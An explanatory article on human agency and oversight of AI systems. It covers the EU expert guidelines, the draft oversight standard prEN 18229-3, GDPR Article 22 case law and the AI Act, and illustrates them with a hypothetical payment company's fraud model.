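# Human agency and oversight of AI in security and reputational risk management

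## What is the requirement for human agency and oversight?

Human agency and oversight requires organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) to ensure that people can understand what an AI system does to them, make up their own minds about it, and overrule it when it is wrong. The term comes from a group of experts that advised the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). In April 2019 the group listed it first among seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, but lawmakers have since made parts of the requirement compulsory, chiefly in the EU AI Act. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had already restricted decisions made by machines alone. Many organisations also assign people to oversee AI because they expect those people to protect them from lawsuits and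 bad publicity.

### How the requirement came about

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work, describes it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The 52 members came from academia, industry and civil society, including consumer organisations and trade unions. They had to adopt their text by consensus within nine months, a deadline that some members criticised.

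Agency and oversight were originally separate requirements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, to stress that all were equally important. Human oversight fell under "Governance of AI Autonomy", where the group wrote that more autonomous systems need more testing and stricter governance, and that people who work with a system must be allowed to depart from its recommendations. Another requirement, respect for human autonomy, addressed the concern that heavily personalised products can steer people's choices through manipulative nudging.

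The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. The other six are technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The final text of 8 April 2019 combined two earlier items into the requirement for human agency and oversight, after a six-week consultation that drew more than 500 comments. Its position probably does not mean that it ranks above the others. The requirements derive from four ethical principles, and respect for human autonomy is first on that list too.

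Some commenters had complained that the draft blurred ethics and law and, at worst, invited "ethics-washing", where a company adopts ethical principles as a substitute for regulation. The group responded by making "lawful" a separate component of trustworthy AI. According to Smuha, the members also wanted to go beyond principles because adherence to voluntary guidelines could otherwise become "an empty PR-exercise". They therefore wrote a list of practical questions, which they had hoped to test on real uses of AI before releasing it. The deadline made that impossible, so they published the first version with the guidelines, and testing followed in the second half of 2019. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part.

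The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the revised list in July 2020 as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Organisations fill it in themselves, ideally with engineers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff working together. The experts do not guarantee that a system assessed in this way meets the seven requirements.

### Agency and oversight are separate things

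A hypothetical payment company uses a model that freezes 1,000 accounts a day for suspected fraud. Some of the accounts belong to criminals, but others belong to people who bought something expensive on holiday and now cannot pay their rent.

Human agency is the ability of people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, to make informed choices and to contest its decisions. At the payment company, these people are the account holders and the fraud analysts who work with the model's output. Most of the agency questions in the list from the High-Level Expert Group on AI concern what such people know and how the system influences them, including whether they realise that a decision came from an algorithm, could mistake the system for a human being, or might rely on it too much. Other questions cover attachment, addiction and manipulation, which matter more for a companion chatbot than for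 a fraud model. A customer of the payment company would want to know that a model froze the account, and whether the helper in the support chat is a person. The pressing question for an analyst is whether she relies on the model too much to disagree with it when its output is near-certain.

The right to contest appears elsewhere in the list, under accountability, where organisations have to say whether they have "redress by design". The experts mean ways, planned from the design stage, of finding and correcting wrong decisions, including those made by a perfectly functioning system. This is important for the payment company because fraud models work with probabilities, so even a faultless model will still freeze the accounts of innocent people.

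*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary to reduce risk. "Deliberate" means that somebody holds the role and has training for it. An employee who happens to notice a strange freeze is useful, but this does not count as company oversight. Under the same definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

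The oversight part of the assessment list has no such measure. An organisation states which mode of oversight it uses, whether the people concerned have had specific training, whether it can detect and respond to adverse effects, whether there is a stop button or a safe way to abort, and what extra controls it has for self-learning or autonomous systems. These questions are sensible, but the payment company could answer them all well without ever counting how many wrong freezes its analysts catch.

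A company can also do well on one half of the requirement and badly on the other. If skilled analysts lift most mistaken account freezes within an hour, oversight is good, but a customer whose account stays frozen may never learn why or whom to ask. Other companies have clear notices and a proper appeals desk but nobody watching the model.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The guidelines name three modes of oversight. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces a decision and moves on to the next one.

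| Mode | What people do | Everyday example | At the payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Take part in each decision before it has effect | A mail program drafts replies, and the user presses "send" | No freeze takes effect until an analyst confirms it |
| Human-on-the-loop | Monitor a system that acts by itself, and intervene when needed | One shop assistant watches eight self-service tills | The model freezes accounts at once; analysts watch and lift wrong freezes |
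| Human-in-command | Decide whether, when and how to use the system at all, and watch its wider effects | A head teacher decides which exams, if any, a marking program may grade | Managers decide whether the model may freeze accounts or only flag them |

The modes can coexist, and organisations filling in the list may tick more than one. The first mode requires human intervention in every decision cycle, which the glossary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI describes as "in many cases neither possible nor desirable". If staff at the payment company spent five minutes on each of 1,000 freezes a day, the work would take about 83 hours, or more than ten people full time, and a real fraudster could empty an account while its case waited in the queue.

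Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the modes of oversight to levels of risk. They name financial fraud detection as a natural case for human-on-the-loop because monitoring and occasional intervention do not slow operations down. This advice fits a model that only flags transactions, but it fits one that freezes accounts less well, since they reserve human-on-the-loop for low-risk systems and losing access to one's wages is not a low risk for the person concerned.

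In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that human-in-the-loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to human-on-the-loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then gradually released as confidence in the system grows. The exception to this shift was a defence project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however good the technology is.

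The terms are less settled than the table suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation it meant an operator who prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons it meant a person who authorises an action, and in machine learning it meant someone whose feedback trains the model. Authors also disagree about how to classify a given case. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which is closer to human-in-the-loop as the table defines it.

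### Why a person in the loop may not be an overseer

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clear this up by asking what causes a decision. A person in the loop works as a gate, because the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop works as a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result. They illustrate the difference with levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation. On level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and on level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of role the human has, although the scale treats it as one more small step. At the payment company, no account would be frozen while the analyst was at lunch if she were in the loop, whereas every suspected account would be frozen if she were on the loop.

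Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and is in a position to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. This makes oversight a demanding form of human-on-the-loop, so being in or on the loop is not sufficient. An approval step shows only that somebody acted. An analyst who has to click "approve" 1,000 times a day and does so without looking is in the loop but does not oversee the system. A small team with time, data and authority, however, might notice that freezes in one town have tripled since last night's software update and switch off the faulty rule. Baum and Laux therefore conclude that good monitoring may protect people better than perfunctory approval of every case.

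Monitoring does not have to happen in real time. Baum and Laux distinguish real-time monitoring from periodic review, such as a weekly audit, and from limits set in advance, such as a rule that the model may never freeze an account on the day wages arrive. The three approaches protect different people. A weekly audit can improve later decisions, but it comes too late to help a customer whose card failed earlier that week.

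Baum and Laux argue on conceptual grounds that good monitoring *may* work better than having people approve decisions, but they did not test one against the other. Earlier experiments support their criticism of approval. People who received algorithmic risk scores sometimes made worse and less fair decisions, even though the decision was formally theirs. Baum and Laux acknowledge that monitoring is also difficult, because people must stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part. They also leave open how much risk reduction counts as "substantial". Their argument does not justify taking people out of the loop and calling the result oversight.

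Oversight is also difficult in practice because the only person who could oversee the system is often the one who already operates it. An analyst who confirms freezes all day is part of the system she is supposed to judge. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person at another level to look at patterns across many decisions, but they accept that the tension remains.

Other research has begun to use the distinction, including *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), but usage still varies. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as doing real-time oversight, and do not ask whether the report could have gone out without her.

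Perfunctory approval has several causes. One is workload. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may place a person "in the loop" while the real workflow leaves that person little time. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Mitchell and colleagues add "approval fatigue", which sets in when people confirm so many requests that they stop reading them. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, notes that some decision-makers do the opposite and reject a system's suggestions on principle, which can also make results worse. Experiments can measure how common these failings are.

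### What organisations hope to gain

Security risk is the chance that an organisation suffers a loss because someone steals, alters or blocks data, money or systems. AI systems can reduce this risk, as a fraud model does, but they can also add to it, since attackers may corrupt a model's training data or adapt their behaviour so that the model classifies it as normal. Reputational risk is the chance of loss because customers, staff, investors or the public come to think worse of the organisation. The payment company faces both risks, because thieves get the money if it freezes too few accounts, and honest customers leave and tell others why if it freezes too many.

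Human oversight is meant to protect against these risks by reducing harm. A person checks what the system does and catches some of its errors, so fewer people come to harm, and those who do suffer less. This leads to fewer complaints, lawsuits and fines, and gives the public fewer reasons to lose trust. Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly claim that training the people in charge to recognise flaws and verify facts helps to prevent unintentional breaches, reputational damage and lost profit, but they cite another work for this and do not test it. The argument is plausible, but any step in it could turn out to be false. The analyst may miss the error, or find it only after a customer's rent was due. A regulator may object to the procedure even if nobody lost money, and the public may remember one pensioner whose account stayed frozen over Christmas better than the hundreds of freezes that analysts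 lifted in time. Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse problem, an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

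## What does a person overseeing an AI system do?

Whether overseers have the means to prevent harm depends largely on decisions made before their first shift. Their employer has to work out what the system can get wrong and how quickly a person would need to react, choose how to monitor it, and find staff. Those people then need information, powers and a place to record what they did. They start monitoring and intervening only after these steps. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are turning this sequence into a standard on human oversight, currently a draft called prEN 18229-3.

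### The draft standard and its status

The draft belongs to a family of standards that support the EU AI Act. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. They have a good reason to follow the standard once it is final, because a standard that appears in the EU's Official Journal gives those who follow it a "presumption of conformity", according to the law blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Authorities then assume that a provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

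prEN 18229-3 has not got that far. In February 2026 human oversight still shared a draft with logging and transparency, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported, and it became a separate part later. DIN published that part on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its project page still lists the document as a draft.

The remaining steps could be quick. CEN and CENELEC (2025) want the AI standards available by the end of 2026, and to save time they allow a draft that passes its public enquiry to skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. However, a sister standard on quality management did not win enough votes in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, and ETUC counted 1,288 comments on it. In late November,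 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

DIN sells the draft for about 105 euros and provides only the table of contents for free. The headings show the order of the work and which subjects get a clause, but not the exact duties.

### From a risk to a way of watching

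The work starts with "risk scenarios", which need to be more specific than "the model may be wrong" to be useful. In one scenario at the payment company, a customer books a flight abroad on Friday evening, the model freezes her account, and her rent payment bounces on Monday morning. In another, criminals discover what size of transfer the model doesn't flag. In a third, a software update causes the model to flag everyone in one town as suspicious. A fraud analyst could deal with the first, but the others need security staff and an engineer.

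The next heading is "reaction timeframe", which in practice means the time between the system's output and the harm. The customer with the rent payment has about sixty hours, so a review on Saturday would be soon enough to help her, if a reviewer is working that day. A customer whose card fails at a supermarket till has no time. The same model therefore needs more than one kind of oversight.

The draft has three categories of measure:

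- **Retrospective review** means looking at decisions after they have taken effect. An analyst might open a batch of yesterday's freezes each morning. Like a weekly audit, this comes too late for the customer at the till.
- **Alert-triggered intervention** means that a signal calls a person in. The company could set an alarm for any hour in which freezes double, or for any freeze on an account that receives a pension. This saves attention, but only for problems that somebody foresaw, and staff soon learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often.
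- **Continuous monitoring** means that a person watches while the system works. It suits fast-moving situations in which nobody can define the alarm in advance, such as a new type of attack. It is also the hardest to keep up, because it demands constant alertness.

None of these categories is human-in-the-loop approval of every decision. Judging by the headings, the draft requires something like that only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For those systems, the provider must use technical means to prevent the release of identifications that nobody has reviewed.

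Sometimes a person cannot react in time. A card payment, for example, goes through in a second or two, too fast for an analyst to read the case. The draft has a short clause on "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", but the free table of contents does not give the rule. The clause directly follows the one on selecting and documenting measures, which suggests that infeasibility is meant as a problem to solve within risk management, and probably not as an exemption from oversight.

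To solve this, the payment company could, for example, let the model decline a single payment but not freeze a whole account, or make every freeze expire after 24 hours unless an analyst confirms it. The second rule keeps accounts from staying frozen because nobody reviewed them, but a thief who knows the rule could wait out the freeze. Gaube and colleagues likewise suggest containment for systems of many interacting models, where they think real-time oversight may be infeasible. They use the term for guardrails that developers put in place before anyone uses the system.

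### People, information and records

The provider implements the oversight measures that are built into the product, and the deployer implements the others. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists the deployer's tasks under the AI Act: run the system according to its instructions, implement the oversight measures, make sure that the input data are relevant and representative enough, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions appear. The draft standard has a clause on "limitations on residual risk" for measures that the deployer implements. A sensible limit would stop a provider from selling a poor model and relying on the customer's staff to watch it closely.

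The draft calls the people who do this work "designated persons" and has clauses on their training material, help with interpreting outputs, overload and conflict, and periodic review of their assignments. Two more clauses cover making people aware of automation bias and testing for it. Testing is more demanding, because a slide in a training course can create awareness, but a test needs cases with known errors and a count of how many people notice them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same range for oversight in general, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether overseers are effective.

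Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the signs a reviewer needs are available, whether she notices them, and whether she interprets them correctly. At the payment company, a flight booking that explains a foreign purchase may be in another department's database, where she can't see it. If the booking is on the fourth tab of her screen, she may not notice it. If she sees it but believes that thieves often book flights, she may take it as further evidence of fraud. A better interface would help her notice the booking, but it would not supply the missing data or correct the mistaken belief.

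The last part of oversight is keeping records. The draft has headings on instructions for use and technical documentation, and a related draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), deals with logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. For each freeze, the payment company would want to record what the model produced, what information the analyst had, what she decided and why, and how long she took. Without the time, nobody could later tell whether she had reviewed the case or just clicked through it. The company should also log the cases that no one looked at, since otherwise its records will make oversight appear more complete than it was.

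### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

The draft specifies four functions that let a designated person intervene. The terms follow the wording of the AI Act, and they ordinarily mean different things.

To **disregard** an output is to take no action on it. For example, if the model flags an account and the analyst judges the payment harmless, the account stays open. This works only if the output has no effect until a person acts. To **override** an output is to replace the system's decision with another. For example, the model may propose a freeze, and the analyst may block only transfers abroad.

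To **reverse** is to undo something that has already happened. Lifting a freeze is easy, but the company may also have to resend the rent payment, refund a late fee and withdraw a fraud warning that it passed to other banks. It cannot undo a landlord's notice to quit, which is a reason to look at the reaction timeframe before relying on reversal.

The fourth function is to bring the system to a **safe state**, which may take more than an off switch. If an engineer only turns the fraud model off, new fraud may go undetected that afternoon, and someone still has to decide what to do with the accounts the model froze that morning. Keeping them all frozen harms customers, but reopening them all helps criminals. A safe state might use older, cruder fraud rules and put the frozen accounts in a queue for urgent review. Someone has to design and rehearse this arrangement beforehand, because it is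 hard to improvise well during an incident.

Staff may have a button that stops an AI system and still be unable to use it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the capability of overseers, which includes their authority and skill, from the feasibility of an intervention, which depends on its effort, cost and urgency. A junior analyst with permission to stop the model may still hesitate if an hour without it costs the company more than she earns in a year.

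### Who oversees what

A single analyst with four buttons cannot do all of this, and Gaube and colleagues offer a way to divide the work. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It separates the *task layer*, where people and machines do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where other people watch that work and step in.

One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The task layer contains the tool, the radiologists who use it and the hospital's clinical protocols. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the patients or the machines change. At the payment company, the fraud analysts who use the model to investigate cases are in the task layer. Whoever checks whether the model and the analysts together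 are freezing the wrong people's accounts is in the oversight layer. One person can have roles in both layers, like a radiologist who uses the tool and also overrules it.

The oversight layer usually has to be split further. In *real-time oversight*, a person corrects or halts individual outputs before they do harm, as when an analyst lifts a freeze. In *systemic oversight*, people review aggregate results over days or weeks and change the system itself. A model team might find that people who recently replaced their phones make up a growing share of wrong freezes, and retrain the model. In *compliance oversight*, people enforce laws and contracts. Gaube and colleagues define it as monitoring in real time, but their own example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order retraining, which is unlikely to happen in real time. Compliance oversight seems to differ from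 the other kinds more in its purpose than in its speed.

This division only partly matches the categories in the draft standard, which sort measures by when a person looks. Gaube and colleagues focus more on what the person can change. An analyst who reopens yesterday's freezes is doing retrospective review, but she corrects individual cases without changing the model.

At each level, people repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and check what their intervention did. They also have to pass information between levels. If an analyst lifts freezes for forty customers from the same town and tells nobody, she helps those customers, but the faulty rule that caused the freezes stays in place.

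Gaube and colleagues describe three goals for oversight, each harder to reach than the one before. *Handover* means that people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if a fraud model crashes, analysts apply the older rules until it is back. *Error detection* is harder because the system appears to be working, and a person has to spot the bad output and decide whether to override it. *Synergy* requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

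Reviewers can detect many of a model's errors without achieving synergy, and the difference is easy to miss. Suppose that 100 of the day's 1,000 freezes are wrong. Reviewers lift 60 of them but also lift 80 freezes on real criminals. The model alone made 100 mistakes, while the model and its reviewers together made 120, so a company that counts only the 60 corrected freezes will overrate its oversight.

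To make the framework usable, its designers turned it into a template for documenting tasks, people, powers and procedures. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it usefully exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the problem to the other. But the designers ran the trials themselves, and they reported better reflection and clearer responsibilities rather than a reduction in harm.

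### What an overseer needs

The template shows where people are placed, but not whether a particular person can do the job. Sterz and colleagues have proposed a strict test for that. As *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. All four conditions are necessary, so no amount of one makes up for the lack of another.

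**Causal power** is the means to intervene and so reduce the risk. An analyst lacks it if her screen lets her comment on a freeze but not lift it, or if lifting it requires the signature of a manager who has left for the day.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to identify what would reduce it. The analyst lacks it when she sees only a fraud score of 97 out of 100, so even if she has every power in the draft standard, she has no grounds for using any of them.

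**Self-control** means being in charge of one's own actions. Faas and colleagues give fatigue and drunkenness as examples of its absence. Fatigue is the more likely problem at a payment company, where a careful analyst may become careless after 200 cases. Her fatigue depends more on the rota than on her character.

**Fitting intentions** means wanting to do the job properly. Employers can undermine this without noticing. If the company pays a bonus for closed cases, agreeing with the model is the quickest way to earn it, and Gaube and colleagues name such productivity targets among the obstacles to oversight. McClune's opinion column *AI’s human in the loop means you* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI, which relies on hundreds of contractors to grade its models' answers. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that several had lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading. They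 had the access and the skill to do the job properly. Their dismissals show that hiring people does not guarantee human judgement, though a few cases cannot show how common the practice is.

The test is probably too generous in that an analyst who meets all four conditions can still miss a clever fraud or wrongly suspect an honest customer. "Effective" therefore has to mean something like "well placed to succeed". The conditions are also matters of degree, and nobody has set how much knowledge or alertness is enough. They are more useful for finding what oversight lacks than for certifying that it is good.

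Motivation depends on the design of the work as well as on pay. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, with a sample solution on paper. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for undeserved points there, or concentrating on borderline cases. Afterwards they asked for a clear role, insight into how the system decided, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers. The workshops were small, the participants were new to the task, and the main findings concern how the work felt, not how many grading errors a method catches. Still, a shortage of time hampered the participants despite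 their expertise and good intentions.

Gaube and colleagues warn that people who hand their work to an AI system get less practice at it and may lose the skill they need to oversee the system. To keep its analysts in practice, a payment company could have them investigate some cases without seeing the model's score. McClune describes senior staff who return as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the workers they replaced with AI.

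### Two reviewers and 1,000 frozen accounts

Suppose the payment company's two reviewers are trained, rested and well informed, and both are allowed to lift any freeze. If each has six hours a day for reviews, they have 12 hours together, or about 43 seconds for each of the 1,000 accounts the model freezes daily.

That is enough time to read a name, a score and perhaps the last few payments. A proper review, which means checking the account's history and looking for an innocent explanation, might take six minutes. At that pace the two reviewers get through 120 cases a day, or 12% of the daily total. If the company reviews every case in order, the backlog grows by 880 a day. After five days it reaches 4,400, and the last customer in the queue will wait about 37 working days.

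To compare the options, assume again that 100 of the 1,000 freezes are wrong, and that a reviewer with six minutes recognises every wrong freeze she sees. The second assumption overstates reviewers' accuracy, so the numbers below are upper limits.

| Choice | Proper reviews a day | Wrong freezes found | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at every case for 43 seconds | 0 | Unknown | Full records of very little checking |
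| Hire enough reviewers for every case | 1,000 | 100 | 17 reviewers on duty each day |
| Review a random sample | 120 | About 12 | About 88 customers stay frozen |
| Review the freezes likeliest to be wrong | 120 | 36, if three in ten of them are wrong | 64 customers stay frozen |
| Freeze only the 120 most certain cases | 120 | All that occur | At least 780 criminals keep their accounts |

Hiring enough reviewers is expensive. Reviewing everything takes 100 hours a day, which requires 17 reviewers. If the model runs seven days a week and people work five, the company needs 24, not counting cover for illness and holidays. Better tools would reduce that number, but by less than one might hope. Cutting a review from six minutes to four raises the share that two people can cover from 12% to 18%.

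Random sampling is much better suited to systemic oversight than to protecting individual customers, since seven out of eight wrong freezes never reach a reviewer. The company can use the samples to estimate how many of the model's freezes are wrong. If 12 of 120 randomly chosen freezes are wrong, the true share is probably between 5% and 15%, and a working week of such samples narrows this to about 8% to 12%. A sudden rise in the share would show that something had broken.

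In this example, the same two people find three times as many mistakes when they review the riskiest cases. The risk ranking should account for the harm a mistake would do as well as the chance of one, so that an account with wages in it comes before one that has been dormant for years. If the ranking relies on the model's own confidence, no one will review a wrong freeze that the model was nearly certain about. The company can guard against this by reserving 20 of the 120 reviews for random cases. It would find about four fewer mistakes a day, but it would learn whether the ranking is reliable.

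Companies may be slowest to consider reducing automated freezes, because it looks like giving in to fraud, and at the extreme shown in the table it would be. But a model can also trigger milder measures, such as holding a large transfer for a day or asking the customer to confirm it through a second channel, while wages still arrive and the rent still goes out. If the company found such a measure for the 500 least certain cases, the same two reviewers could properly check 24% of the remaining freezes instead of 12%. Some thieves would get past the milder measure, and the company would have to count the money they stole.

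## What do laws count as real human involvement?

If the payment company's two reviewers glance at all 1,000 frozen accounts for 43 seconds each, its records will show a human check on every freeze. Whether a court would accept this as human involvement depends on the law. Under the GDPR and newer rules in the United Kingdom and California, real human involvement exempts a decision from the special rules for automated decisions. Organisations therefore gain by showing that a person decided, and regulators have had to work out when that person is only there for show. The EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It regulates these systems strictly because of their purpose, so they stay high-risk however many people check their output.

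### Decisions by machine alone under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The law's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

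Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Having an employee click "confirm" is therefore not enough, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The guidelines do not bind courts, but later tests elsewhere closely resemble them.

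The payment company's model freezes accounts immediately and analysts review them afterwards, so no human takes part in the decision to freeze. An analyst who lifts a Friday freeze on Saturday provides the human intervention that Article 22 requires as a safeguard, but the freeze was still an automated decision. Cutting a customer off from their wages is almost certainly serious enough for the article to apply, whereas declining one card payment probably is not. The company may have a good legal ground for automatic freezes, since the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise them. But it would need to identify that ground and could not rely on its analysts' later review instead.

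### When a score is already the decision

Many organisations buy a score from another company and have their own staff make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the data and the calculation, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

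The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

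After SCHUFA, having a person make the final decision is not enough to count as human involvement if she merely follows the score. But the ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and a rate of agreement would be a poor test on its own. An analyst who agrees with a fraud score in 98 cases out of 100 may be rubber-stamping it, or the score may be right in all 98. To tell the difference, a court would have to look at what information she had, how long she spent on each case, and what happened in the other two. The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning probably applies to a vendor's fraud score if the client closes accounts based on it.

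A second ruling, from February 2025, concerned what the person is entitled to know. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the Court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the customer could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

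The payment company could, for instance, tell a customer that the model would not have frozen her account if she had made the same purchase from her usual phone. She could check that explanation and dispute it, but a thief could also learn from it. The Court did not let companies refuse an explanation merely by calling their method a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Explaining a model that the company's own staff do not understand is a separate difficulty.

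In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider package on data law, separate from the amendments to the AI Act that have since become law. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would weaken a customer's argument that the payment company doesn't need to freeze accounts automatically because it has analysts. The proposal would not define real human involvement, so the guidelines and SCHUFA would remain relevant.

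### What providers must build and deployers must staff

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

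The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They also need the power to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The draft standard prEN 18229-3 takes these powers from this article.

Providers have to enable reviewers to do the things on this list "as appropriate and proportionate". This duty concerns what reviewers are able to do, so a system could comply even if its reviewers miss most errors. The word "effectively" in the opening paragraph may give authorities a way to object in such a case, but the article sets no minimum catch rate (the share of the system's wrong decisions that reviewers correct). The article also doesn't generally require a person to take part in each decision, so a provider can comply by using human-on-the-loop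 oversight.

The exception is remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's face recognition system, in a country that allows it, identified a visitor as someone banned for violence, the stadium could not eject him on one steward's opinion alone. According to the Act's preamble, the system's logs can serve as the record of the two checks. This saves paperwork, but the logs show little about how carefully either person checked the match.

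The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Lawmakers can therefore remove the strongest check where people may need it most, since a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation. Some protection remains when police search recorded footage, because the European Commission's *Article 26* bars them from relying solely on the system's output for a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person.

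Article 26 mainly sets out the duties of deployers, who must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define these terms. "Support" presumably includes enough time and a manager who backs up a reviewer's override. If so, a deployer that allows 43 seconds for a six-minute job would have trouble showing compliance. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, which an employer could cite to justify a smaller team.

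Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. When they suspend a system because it may present a risk, they must also inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

This duty to find competent reviewers is stricter than the Act's general rule on training staff about AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amended rule requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. An introductory course for all employees may satisfy that rule, but it would hardly make someone competent to overrule a system that ranks job applicants.

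### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people if a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties apply even when a person makes the final decision.

The right to an explanation works similarly. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

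When a bank employee carefully reviews a credit score and other documents before refusing a loan, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply unless the score effectively settled the matter. Article 86 of the EU AI Act could still entitle the applicant to learn how the bank used the score, because it also covers decisions with genuine human involvement.

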